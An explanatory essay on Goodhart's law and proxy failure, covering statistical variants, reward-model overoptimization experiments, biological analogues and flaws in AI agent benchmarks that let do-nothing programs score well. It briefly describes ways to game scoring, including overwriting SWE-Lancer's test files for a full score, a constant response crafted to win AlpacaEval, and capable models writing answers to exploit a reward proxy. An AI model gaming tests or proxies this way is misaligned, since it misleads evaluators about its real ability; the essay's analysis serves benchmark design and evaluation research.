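# Scoring criteria that things without agency can satisfy: Goodhart's law and proxy objectives beyond agents

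## What is a proxy objective, and what counts as a non-agent?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something they want but cannot measure. For example, a school board that wants good teaching might use test scores, and a website owner who wants satisfied readers might count clicks. A proxy can work well for years, then stop tracking what it stands for once people start choosing or making things for the sake of the score. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

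Something can get a high score without trying to, because scoring means measuring some property of a thing, and a stone, a sentence, or a program that does nothing can have that property. The familiar examples of Goodhart's law involve people gaming a measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how English hospitals with waiting-time targets turned stretchers into "beds" by putting them in hallways. When something that isn't trying gets the top score, it takes some care to say what went wrong, or whether anything did.

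### Scores, goals and proxies

A scoring criterion is a function *f* that assigns a number *f*(*x*), the score, to each candidate *x* in a set *X*. The candidates might be exam scripts, chatbots, job applicants or possible states of a room. A pass-or-fail test is also a scoring criterion, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes most optimisation as someone or something searching a space for an input that scores high on a function.

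The goal is a second function, *g*, on the same set, where *g*(*x*) is the value that the people who set the criterion would place on *x* if they knew everything relevant about it. In most cases that matter, nobody can compute *g*, and often nobody can write it down. (Demski and Garrabrant list "We don't know what we want" first among the difficulties in handing one's goals to another system.) So people use a proxy, *f*, that they can compute and that has risen and fallen with *g* in their experience.

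Thomas and Uminsky give a medical example of the gap between the two. Researchers searched electronic medical records for the factors that best predict a stroke, and among the strongest they found accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. None of these makes sense as a risk factor. A stroke is a region of the brain losing its oxygen, but the records contained only billing codes, and a patient gets the code for a stroke only if she can reach a doctor, goes to one and receives the right tests. The model was largely predicting who uses health care. In the notation above, *x* is a patient, *g*(*x*) is whether she had a stroke, and *f*(*x*) is whether the code appears in her chart.

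Thomas and Uminsky conclude from cases like this one that any metric is just a proxy for what people really care about, which is probably too broad. A freight lift has a weight limit because its cable has to bear the weight, so the weight measured by the scale is what matters. Whether *f* is a proxy depends on the *g* that somebody had in mind, so the same measurement can be a proxy when used for one purpose and the actual goal when used for another.

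The definition allows *X* to contain anything, including people, programs, rocks, sentences and whole arrangements of the world. The function *f* can be anything measurable, such as mass, temperature or the number of smiles that a camera finds in a street. If a prize goes to the heaviest entrant, for example, a boulder will beat a wrestler. In practice the entry rule excludes boulders, since nothing in *f* does.

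A proxy can depend on an unwritten rule about which things get scored. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 US states when they wrote, that relies mainly on sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammatical agreement. Those features plausibly go with good writing among pupils who are trying to say something. But the software also gives high scores to gibberish that a computer program makes by stringing sophisticated words together at random. Its designers had assumed a particular *X*, the set of things to be scored, that did not include such gibberish.

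### Agents and non-agents

Here, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects and would choose differently if those effects changed. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

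In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that knows these probabilities chooses right.

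A clockwork toy (not in the original) that can only go right, and that slips as often as the mouse does, also scores 0.70. No number of trials under these conditions will separate the toy from the mouse by score. If the probability that the cheese is on the right then changes to 0.1, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse switches to the left and still scores 0.70, while the toy drops to 0.30. The mouse is an agent because of what it would do under conditions that the original test never included, so its agency cannot be determined from its score on that test alone.

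Anything that fails the definition is a non-agent. That covers a mixed population:

- Inert objects, such as the rock, or the bottle cap in Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle. Filan takes agency to be a mechanical fact about how a system works, so good results alone don't confer it.
- Fixed texts and pictures, which someone else may have made with great cunning.
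- Lookup tables, which store an answer for every question. The answer varies with the question but never with what the answer will bring about.
- Simple controllers, of which the thermostat is everyone's favourite and the most disputed.

A null system is a non-agent whose output does not depend on its input. A program that does nothing is a null system, and so is one that always prints the same sentence. The term adapts "null model" from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), where it refers to a chatbot that returned the same response to every instruction. That null model reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of language models. People crafted the response to score well, but the null model itself made no choices. A thermostat or a lookup table is a non-agent but not a null system, because its output varies with its input.

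The thermostat is a hard case because its behaviour looks purposeful. Kenton and colleagues settle it by imagining that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would likely have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts their definition, likewise finds that the thermostat has no model of outcomes beyond the one implicit in its design. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The training process is an agent, but the resulting policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. Anyone using this definition therefore has to specify whether the system being judged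 includes the process that created it.

Many people use the word "agent" differently. Russell and Norvig make the thermostat a standard example of a "simple reflex agent". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes this usage but adopts a more demanding one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the thermostat a "delegated system" rather than an agent, because it compares a temperature with a setpoint and cannot appraise what is significant. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and that most people would resist this. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every such verdict depends on the observer's prior choices, including the choice of boundary. *Formalising the intentional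 stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

The working definition is usable despite these disagreements. All parties can agree that the thermostat, defined as just the box on the wall, keeps calling for "heat" from a machine that now cools. They disagree about whether that disqualifies it from being called an agent. For a scoring criterion, the important things are the behaviour and how much the people who set the criterion care about it.

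### Three ways to keep a room at 20 °C

Suppose a room meets the criterion "the room stays at 20 °C" if every temperature logged by a wall thermometer over the winter is within half a degree of 20, and that three rooms pass. In the first, a person tends a stove. In the second, a thermostat switches a heater on and off. The third is a chamber deep in a cave where, we'll assume, the rock stays near 20 °C all year, so no person or device regulates the temperature. The cave may well be the most dependable, because the person could fall asleep and the heater could break.

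If the owner wants to store old violins, which crack when the temperature swings, then the cave's passing is not a fault in the criterion. The owner wants a steady temperature, so *f* is as good as *g* and the cave is an excellent place for the violins.

Suppose instead that a builder wants a device to install in a thousand new houses. The builder can learn nothing about those houses from the cave's perfect log, so the cave should not pass, but the thermostat's pass is good evidence. If a landlord wants a caretaker who will cope with unforeseen changes, such as an electrician fitting a cooler where the heater used to be, the thermostat's pass is misleading too.

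| What the criterion was for | Person with a stove | Thermostat | Deep cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing violins | Fair pass | Fair pass | Fair pass |
| Choosing a device for other houses | Fair pass | Fair pass | Fault |
| Finding a caretaker who can cope with surprises | Fair pass | Fault | Fault |

The scores are the same in every row, but *g* changes. The fault lies in the difference between *f* and *g*, so nobody could find it by studying *f* or the cave alone. Letting only agents pass would therefore be a bad general repair. That rule would help only the landlord, and it would reject the violin owner's best room and the device the builder is looking for.

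So far *X* has contained systems, and the worry has been that a non-agent, such as the null chatbot, could be scored as a candidate and pass. A separate worry arises when *X* contains states of the world and inanimate objects supply the property that *f* measures. Suppose a tenant who must keep a room at 20 °C for an elderly relative tapes a hand-warmer to the thermometer. The log shows 20 °C while the room is at 9 °C. The candidate being scored is the state of the room, and the hand-warmer replaces the warm air that the score was supposed to detect. Similarly, a camera that counts smiles to measure how happy a street is may count a face on a poster.

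The two worries need separate treatment because a remedy for one can be useless against the other. The tenant is an agent by any definition, and would still pass a test that excluded every cave and thermostat. A better way of measuring whether the relative is warm would help.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and began to target the money supply, which seemed more manageable. It can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with nominal national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances might explain some of this, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

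In 1975, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, offered a law under his own name at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The pressure comes from someone trying to use the regularity as a means of control. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* traces the wording to his paper of that year, which library catalogues list as Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*. He has described the law as a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

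The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." came later and from another field. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the spread of audit in British universities. Keith Hoskin had published a very similar sentence the year before, in a work on accountability.

Neither wording mentions people gaming the measure, although the original account does. Goodhart's entry says that those under control will usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities may bend their own conduct to claim success. The room example suggests how a measure could also fail without anyone gaming it. Among ordinary houses, a steady 20 °C is fair evidence of a careful householder. But if we searched the thermometer logs of every enclosed space in a warm country for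 the steadiest 20 °C, caves might well take many of the top places, even though a cave does nothing to control its temperature. Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind the law, and only one involves agents who manipulate the proxy.

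## Does Goodhart's law need an agent that games the measure?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the four mechanisms that Demski and Garrabrant list. It uses *M* for the proxy and *G* for the goal (the *f* and *g* of the previous section). In its model, a regulator, meaning whoever uses the measure, accepts every state of the world whose *M* reaches a threshold. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimising *M* makes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* collapse. This definition doesn't require the states to contain anyone who cares about *M*.

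### Choosing heavy stones by their size

Suppose a builder needs heavy stones for a sea wall but has no scales. She uses a tape measure to work out each stone's volume and takes the largest stones. This works well on her own beach, because the larger stones there nearly always weigh more.

The stones she chooses will still be a little lighter than she expects, because stones of the same volume can differ in weight. The largest stone on the beach is probably the largest partly because it is heavy and partly because it is light for its size. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. They think nobody can avoid it, since choosing by an inexact measure always means choosing partly for the error. Demski and Garrabrant still suggest it is the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes"), because someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can allow for them.

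Suppose the builder wants larger stones than her beach has and searches further along the coast. The largest ones there are pumice, a volcanic rock so full of gas bubbles that it can float. This is extremal Goodhart: she has searched beyond the range in which she learned that large stones are heavy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The relationship may change abruptly, as it does for the pumice, or for a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Or the relationship may be the same everywhere but more complicated than the regulator's version of it. If stones became slightly less dense with size, for example, the builder might never notice among pebbles, but the error would matter a great deal among boulders. Knowing the usual size of the errors doesn't help her here, because she has no experience with stones like these.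 Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. Among the stones the builder finds, larger ones tend to be heavier. But if she wraps her stones in thick foam so that they don't chip on the journey and measures them afterwards, the foam has added volume to every stone and almost no weight. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this variant doesn't require the regulator to be ignorant. In one of their examples, someone uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. In another, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skill. Scores on two different tests used to correlate partly because some pupils had more of that skill than others, so after the training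 a score on one test predicts the score on the other less well.

In adversarial Goodhart, the familiar kind, the builder starts paying for stones by volume, and a seller hollows them out. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The seller can also do harm without altering any stones or receiving any incentive from the builder. Manheim and Garrabrant give a formula for this, which can be applied to the stones. Suppose the seller wants to get rid of his red stones and keep his grey ones, and he knows that the builder judges weight by volume. He puts out equal numbers of red stones that are light for their size and grey stones that are heavy for their size, so the mix of colours doesn't look odd. When the builder picks the stones that look heaviest, she takes home mostly red ones, and they are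 lighter than she thinks.

In the examples of luck, the pumice and the foam, the measure fails without anyone gaming it. Only the adversarial variant needs a second agent whose goals differ from the builder's, and that agent is the seller. The hollow stone itself has no agency, and neither does the pumice or the constant text that won a chatbot benchmark.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that it defines the regressional and extremal variants statistically but the adversarial one in terms of agents. That seems right, and Manheim and Garrabrant more or less accept it, since their adversaries work by bringing about one of the other three effects. Hollowing out a stone, for example, breaks the link between volume and weight much as wrapping it does, except that someone else does it. The response also objects that regressional Goodhart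 doesn't feel like what the original law was about. This is partly fair, since statisticians already had a name for it, regression to the mean. One can reserve "Goodhart's law" for gaming, which makes an agent necessary by definition, but the builder who selects stones by volume would still end up with pumice in her wall.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let *G* be the weight of a stone, let *M* be the weight that the builder would guess from its volume, and let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the error in her guess, so that

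*M* = *G* + ξ.

Choose the units so that *G* and ξ each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A stone of average weight then has *G* = 0. Assume also that the error is independent of the weight. (For real stones the error would grow with size, which this model ignores.)

If a stone measures *m*, how heavy should she expect it to be? The weight and the error have the same distribution and add up to *m*, so neither has a claim to more than half of it. The expected weight is therefore

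E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m*/2.

A stone that measures 4 has an expected weight of 2 and an expected error of 2. Only about one stone in 430 measures 4 or more. If the error has a different variance, a stone that measures *m* has an expected weight of *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(ξ)). When the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the weight, the expected weight of a stone that measures 4 is 3.2.

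The expected weight keeps rising with *m* in all of these cases, so the builder should still take the largest stone and correct only her forecast of its weight. If every error followed a bell curve and were independent of the goal, searching more beaches would never give her a lighter stone on average.

### When large errors are common

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask what happens to this reassuring result when the errors follow some other distribution. They rank the candidates by *M*, keep the top fraction, and calculate the correlation between *M* and *G* among those kept as the fraction shrinks towards zero.

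With normally distributed errors, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, the paper's approximation implies that *M* remains a useful guide until selection is stricter than about one in 270,000.

The problem is worse when the error follows a power law, which makes very large errors rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, errors become about 5.7 times rarer each time the threshold doubles, from 10 to 20 and again from 20 to 40. Under a bell curve, each doubling would reduce the number of errors by a far larger factor than the last. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scorers, so a higher score within that group is evidence of a worse candidate.

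Suppose *G* lies between 0 and 1 and a candidate needs a score of 10 to pass. The worst candidates, with *G* = 0, pass only if their error is at least 10, and the best, with *G* = 1, only if it is at least 9. Under this power law, errors above any threshold average about 1.67 times that threshold. So the worst candidates that pass have an average score of 16.7, while the best that pass have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. The worst candidates score higher on average because they need a larger error to pass, and under a power law the average overshoot grows with the error needed.

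When the goal is limited and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots show the expected goal rising as selection tightens, then dropping sharply, and finally returning to its level under random selection. They derive a rule of thumb from this case. If *M* and *G* have a correlation of 0.9 over all candidates, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and taking the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. These figures are for this case and shouldn't be applied to every metric with a correlation of 0.9. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. If the goal does, most top scorers really are exceptional, and the correlation among those selected approaches 1. If the error does, that correlation eventually turns negative, though in their plotted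 example this takes a selection of about one in four million.

So the builder needs to know whether exceptionally heavy stones are more common than exceptionally misleading ones. She probably doesn't, because both are rare.

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Pumice violates that assumption because its lightness is what makes its volume misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove one theorem without assuming independence. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens. This happens because worse candidates have thicker-tailed errors, so the most extreme scores come from the worst candidates.

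Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption more systematically. Suppose first that the goal and the error are both normal but may be correlated. Then the expected goal among candidates that score above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. (Setting *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 gives *m*/2 again.) If the goal varies more than the error, this always rises with *m*, even though the correlation among the top scorers still fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law. The condition on the variances does some work. If the error varied more than the goal and ran strongly against it, *a* + *c* could be negative, and larger stones would be lighter on average. But then volume would have pointed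 the wrong way from the start, and the builder would hardly have adopted it.

The other case pairs a goal that can't fall below zero with power-law errors, arranged so that large errors go with small values of the goal. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls towards zero, the worst possible value. It falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, which is the reverse of what happens with independent errors. With one setting of the tail, doubling the selection threshold divides the expected goal by 4, and with a thinner tail it divides it by 16. This single constructed example can't show which pattern is typical, but it does show that the thickness of the tail isn't enough to predict how bad the outcome will be.

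The algebra behind Goodhart's law doesn't require the candidates to be agents. In a small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they are numbers that set how far a recommendation program shifts its next recommendation after a user asks for more or less of something. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the measure underestimates how much the user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The two had a correlation of 0.8 across all the candidates, which many people would be happy with. The simulation drew 100,000 numbers and picked the one that scored highest on the measure. It scored 986 on the goal, while the best of the 100,000 would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider this result suggestive but not compelling, which is fair for a toy model. Still, the candidates were step sizes, which can't game a measure.

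### Picking the best of many finished texts

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind with real language models. The models, from the GPT-3 family, are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful here because of its design.

Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as a proxy for human judgement. Testing when the proxy fails requires many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels and serve as the proxies.

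In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers to a question, the proxy scores them all, and the experimenters keep the one with the highest score. They then look up its gold score. The language model finishes all the answers before the proxy scores any of them, and the experimenters don't train the language model on the scores.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at first rose with *n* and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. They measured the amount of selection by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how much the kept answers differ statistically from what the language model would ordinarily write. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score, counted from its starting level, fitted the curve

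*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The α term is the initial gain from selection, and the β term is the damage, which grows with the square of the distance. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at *d* = α/β all of the gain has gone. Since *d* depends on the logarithm of *n*, it grows slowly: 1,000 answers give a distance of about 2.4, and 60,000 answers only 3.2.

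The curve was chosen from results up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested up to 60,000, where its predictions held. That makes the fit more convincing than one made after all the results were in. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

Gao and colleagues interpret the result with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. If the only problem were normally distributed luck, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. It fell, so they attribute most of the damage to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well after it stopped helping. They didn't expect any adversarial Goodhart, because they thought the models were too weak for it. Two other findings fit with this. A language model with 6 billion parameters produced almost the same gap between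 proxy and gold scores as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are thin evidence. The relationship between the scores also looked similar under reinforcement learning, which changes the language model in response to its scores, and best-of-*n*, which doesn't, so the failure evidently didn't depend on the model adapting to the proxy.

A much more capable language model could in principle write its answers to score well on the proxy, and best-of-*n* would then be selecting among answers from an adversary. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down in that situation. Their gold score is also another model's output, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people say they prefer and what they want.

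In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, to keep the two from drifting too far apart. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a later proof that the penalty can fail when the reward has a heavy tail, because the model can then always behave in some way that gets an arbitrarily high proxy score and a small penalty but a low true reward.

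### Rat tails and peacock tails

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) extend the argument well beyond machine learning. Their first example is ordinary gaming. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Soon people saw rats without tails running around the city, perhaps because the catchers had released them to breed, and some residents started rat farms. John and colleagues argue that the same thing, which they call proxy failure, also happens in brains, ecology and markets, and that nobody needs to intend it.

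John and colleagues' account has four parts. A regulator is anything with an apparent goal that influences other things by feedback. The goal is the state the regulator seeks, and the proxy is the property the feedback depends on. The things that receive the feedback are the "agents". John and colleagues say that these need not be human, conscious or "even active in any sense", but they must have several ways of producing the proxy, which the feedback can influence. Whenever a regulator relies on an imperfect proxy in this way, pressure arises for the proxy and the goal to diverge. They will diverge unless something in the system counterbalances the pressure, so the account predicts a constant risk of failure, not certain failure.

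In peacocks, for example, a peahen benefits from choosing a fit mate but has to judge fitness by signals such as his tail. Males with impressive tails mate more often, and their sons inherit the tails. If some males grow impressive tails without being any fitter, the tail becomes a poorer guide to fitness over the generations. Predation may limit this, because a bird with too large a tail is easier to catch. The peahen needn't have fitness in mind. John and colleagues say that she may act *as if* she were optimising the fitness of her offspring, and they defend this way of talking, known as teleonomic reasoning, as an efficient way to account for what biologists observe.

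The table takes five cases from their much longer list. The last column shows whether each "agent" is also an agent in the sense defined earlier, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects.

| Case | Regulator | Proxy | Their "agent" | An agent in the working sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats in Hanoi | Colonial government | Rat tails | People who bring in tails | Yes |
| Social media | The company | Clicks, time on the platform | Videos and other content | No, though their makers are |
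| Embryo selection in plants | Parent plant | Chemical signal | Embryo | Probably not |
| Sexual selection | The choosing sex | Sexual signal, such as a tail | The displaying sex | Not as far as the tail is concerned |
| Diet | The organism | Sweet and salty tastes | Representations of foods in the brain | No |

Only the rat catchers clearly qualify as agents. A peacock may well choose when to display, but if peahens suddenly preferred short tails, he couldn't shorten his own. His descendants might have shorter tails after many generations, much as a redesigned thermostat could control a cooler even though the one already on the wall can't. In John and colleagues' usage, then, an "agent" is whatever the feedback acts on, which this report calls a candidate.

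The word "agent" caused trouble in the commentaries published alongside the article. Kurth-Nelson (2024) describes the ingredients of proxy failure as a target and an agent that optimises for an approximation of it. In the beach example, that agent would be the builder, whereas in John and colleagues' terms the agents would be the stones. Another commentator thought that the talk of goals and agents was anthropomorphic and misleading, and proposed treating proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control instead. This objection is correct about the vocabulary, but the argument still holds, because every step still works if "candidate" replaces "agent".

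*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, the reply by Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), says that the range of commentaries confirmed their main claim, that all these cases reflect the same core phenomenon. When people from many disciplines recognise a pattern in their own field, that is decent evidence that the pattern is common, but much weaker evidence that a single phenomenon underlies it. The builder, for example, could end up with light stones by luck, by using pumice or foam, or by fraud, and it would be hard to tell which from the wall alone.

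The scope also differs, because John and colleagues describe feedback that continues to act, so that tomorrow's videos or peacocks differ from today's. When a builder picks once from a beach, her preference for large stones doesn't make the stones more like pumice, but she can still be unlucky or pick pumice. A single round of selection is enough for a proxy to fail, though feedback makes matters worse by producing new candidates that score well.

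### Where the optimisation happens

In each of these cases, something compares candidates by their scores and keeps the high ones. The builder does this on the beach, a line of code that finds the largest number in a list does it in best-of-*n*, and peahens do it among peafowl. The selector does the optimising, and the candidates may contribute, as the rat catchers did, but they can also be objects without agency, such as stones.

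The selector doesn't have to be an agent either. If the builder shakes her stones over a coarse sieve, the small ones fall through and the large ones stay on top, including the pumice. The sieve applies the same selection pressure as the tape measure did, and would continue to even if she no longer wanted heavy stones. Manheim and Garrabrant count natural selection as a form of selection pressure too.

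Goodhart's law does require a goal. If a river sorts stones by size and leaves the largest on one bank, nothing has gone wrong even if they are all light pumice, because the river has no goal. The sieve's result is a failure only because its builder wanted heavy stones. Biologists attribute a goal to peahens, so whether the peacock's tail counts as a failed proxy depends partly on whether that attribution is justified.

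Some remedies work only on agents, so it matters in practice whether the candidates include any. If the builder stops telling sellers how she chooses stones, she will probably see fewer hollow ones, but secrecy won't reduce the amount of pumice on a beach. Borrowing scales and weighing a few of the largest stones would expose both the hollow stones and the pumice.

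## Which AI benchmarks give credit to a program that does nothing?

A benchmark is a scoring criterion applied to a fixed set of tasks. Many newer benchmarks test language models on tasks that take several steps, such as searching websites, editing files or changing a customer's booking. Developers call a system tested on these tasks an agent, even if it is a program that does nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for such a benchmark. Task validity holds if a system can complete a task exactly when it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity holds if the scoring rule gives a pass exactly when the system has completed the task. A program that does nothing has none of the abilities in question, so if it passes, at least one of these conditions has failed.

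Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. They found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Many of these problems would not raise the score of a program that does nothing. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, a system could score 100% without solving any tasks, but only by finding and overwriting the test files.

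A benchmark's floor score is the score a null system gets. Sometimes it is easy to predict. On a multiple-choice test with four options and correct answers spread evenly across them, a program that always picks the second option will get about 25%. Other floor scores are harder to predict.

### When the right result is no change

τ-bench is a test of customer service. A simulated customer makes a request, and the system has to follow the company's rules while using tools that read and change a database. Afterwards the scoring software compares the database with the one that a correct response would have left. On some tasks it also looks for required information in the system's messages.

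The designers included some requests that the system should refuse. For example, if a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the system should look up the booking, find that the rules forbid the change, and say no. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the answer key for this task is an unchanged database. A program that returns only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so the scoring software records a pass, even though the program never looked up the booking or answered the customer.

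According to Zhu and colleagues, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible by design, and the do-nothing program passes them all. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The GPT-4o agent's 35% may well include tasks that required real changes to a booking. The do-nothing program fails all of those, so the agent wasn't necessarily worse than useless. Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%, but not every airline score is 38 points too high, because a system that reads the rules and then refuses deserves its pass. However, someone who sees only the total can't tell a system that understands the rules from one that rarely does anything.

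Which condition fails depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, task validity failed, because the silent program did that without any knowledge of tickets. Outcome validity failed if the task is to recognise an impossible request and refuse it, since the program didn't do so. Zhu and colleagues call the flaw a failure of task validity in their main discussion but also list it under their outcome checks, which include a warning against answer keys that a trivial result can match.

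Requiring a message that tells the customer the change isn't possible would fail a silent program, but it would still pass a program that refuses every request in the same words. To fail both programs, the scoring rule would have to require something that varies between bookings, such as the particular rule that forbids the change.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that the retail scoring software passed an empty record on 5 of the 115 retail tasks. The software can still distinguish right results from wrong ones. When they replayed the record of a successful attempt, it scored 1, and the score dropped to 0 when they either corrupted one change to the database or replaced a required answer with a wrong one.

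Five tasks out of 115 is 4.3%, whereas 6% would be about seven tasks. The gap could arise because the two papers count different things, although this is only an inference from their definitions. Zhu and colleagues count the tasks that the designers made impossible, while Zhang and colleagues count the tasks whose answer key requires neither a change to the database nor any particular output. An impossible task that also requires the system to tell the customer some fact belongs in the first count but not the second.

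A program that always returns the same output can also pass if the testers happen to choose only inputs for which that output is correct. Zhu and colleagues' checklist gives the example of relu, a function common in neural networks that returns positive numbers unchanged and returns 0 for anything else. If the testers try only negative numbers, a program that always returns 0 will pass. The task is sound, because writing relu takes some knowledge of programming, but the test accepts a wrong program, which is a failure of outcome validity.

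WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses a language model to judge replies to tasks labelled "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that this judge marks an empty reply as correct. An empty reply doesn't show that the program found out there was no answer to give, so this is also a failure of outcome validity.

### When the grader checks only the form

An empty submission can get full marks even on a task that calls for a page of writing. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of attempts at 15 benchmarks. In one attempt at WildClawBench, Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. It opened the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring software still gave it a perfect score.

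Shao and colleagues measure this kind of error by subtracting the score the work should have received from the score it did receive. Here the gap is 1.00, the largest possible. They classify the model's engagement with the fault as "none", because it did nothing to exploit the scoring software. The model opened the chapter and can presumably summarise one, but the software scored an empty submission, so a program that never opened the file would presumably have received the same score.

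This is a failure of outcome validity. To fix it, Shao and colleagues suggest giving invalid submissions no score.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. In the audits where Shao and colleagues had complete coverage, they found 352 misleading scores. They traced 303 of these to answers that the model could find in public sources, and only 6 to faults in the evaluation software. For WildClawBench, they examined only attempts that already looked suspicious, so their data can't show how often that benchmark gives credit for doing nothing.

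Zhang and colleagues found a more systematic version in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. A system must download pages of trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records with a log of its work. The original scoring rule awards up to 100 points under headings such as correctness, completeness and efficiency, but it never compares the submitted records with the true ones. For correctness, for example, it compares the number of rows submitted with the number the submitter claims to have sent.

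Zhang and colleagues tested three submissions with equally tidy logs. An empty data file scored 0.648 out of 1, while a file of 2,345 invented records and the correct file both scored 0.987. In another test, correct records lost 0.398 when the accompanying report contradicted them, so a system could lose more by misdescribing correct data than by inventing data.

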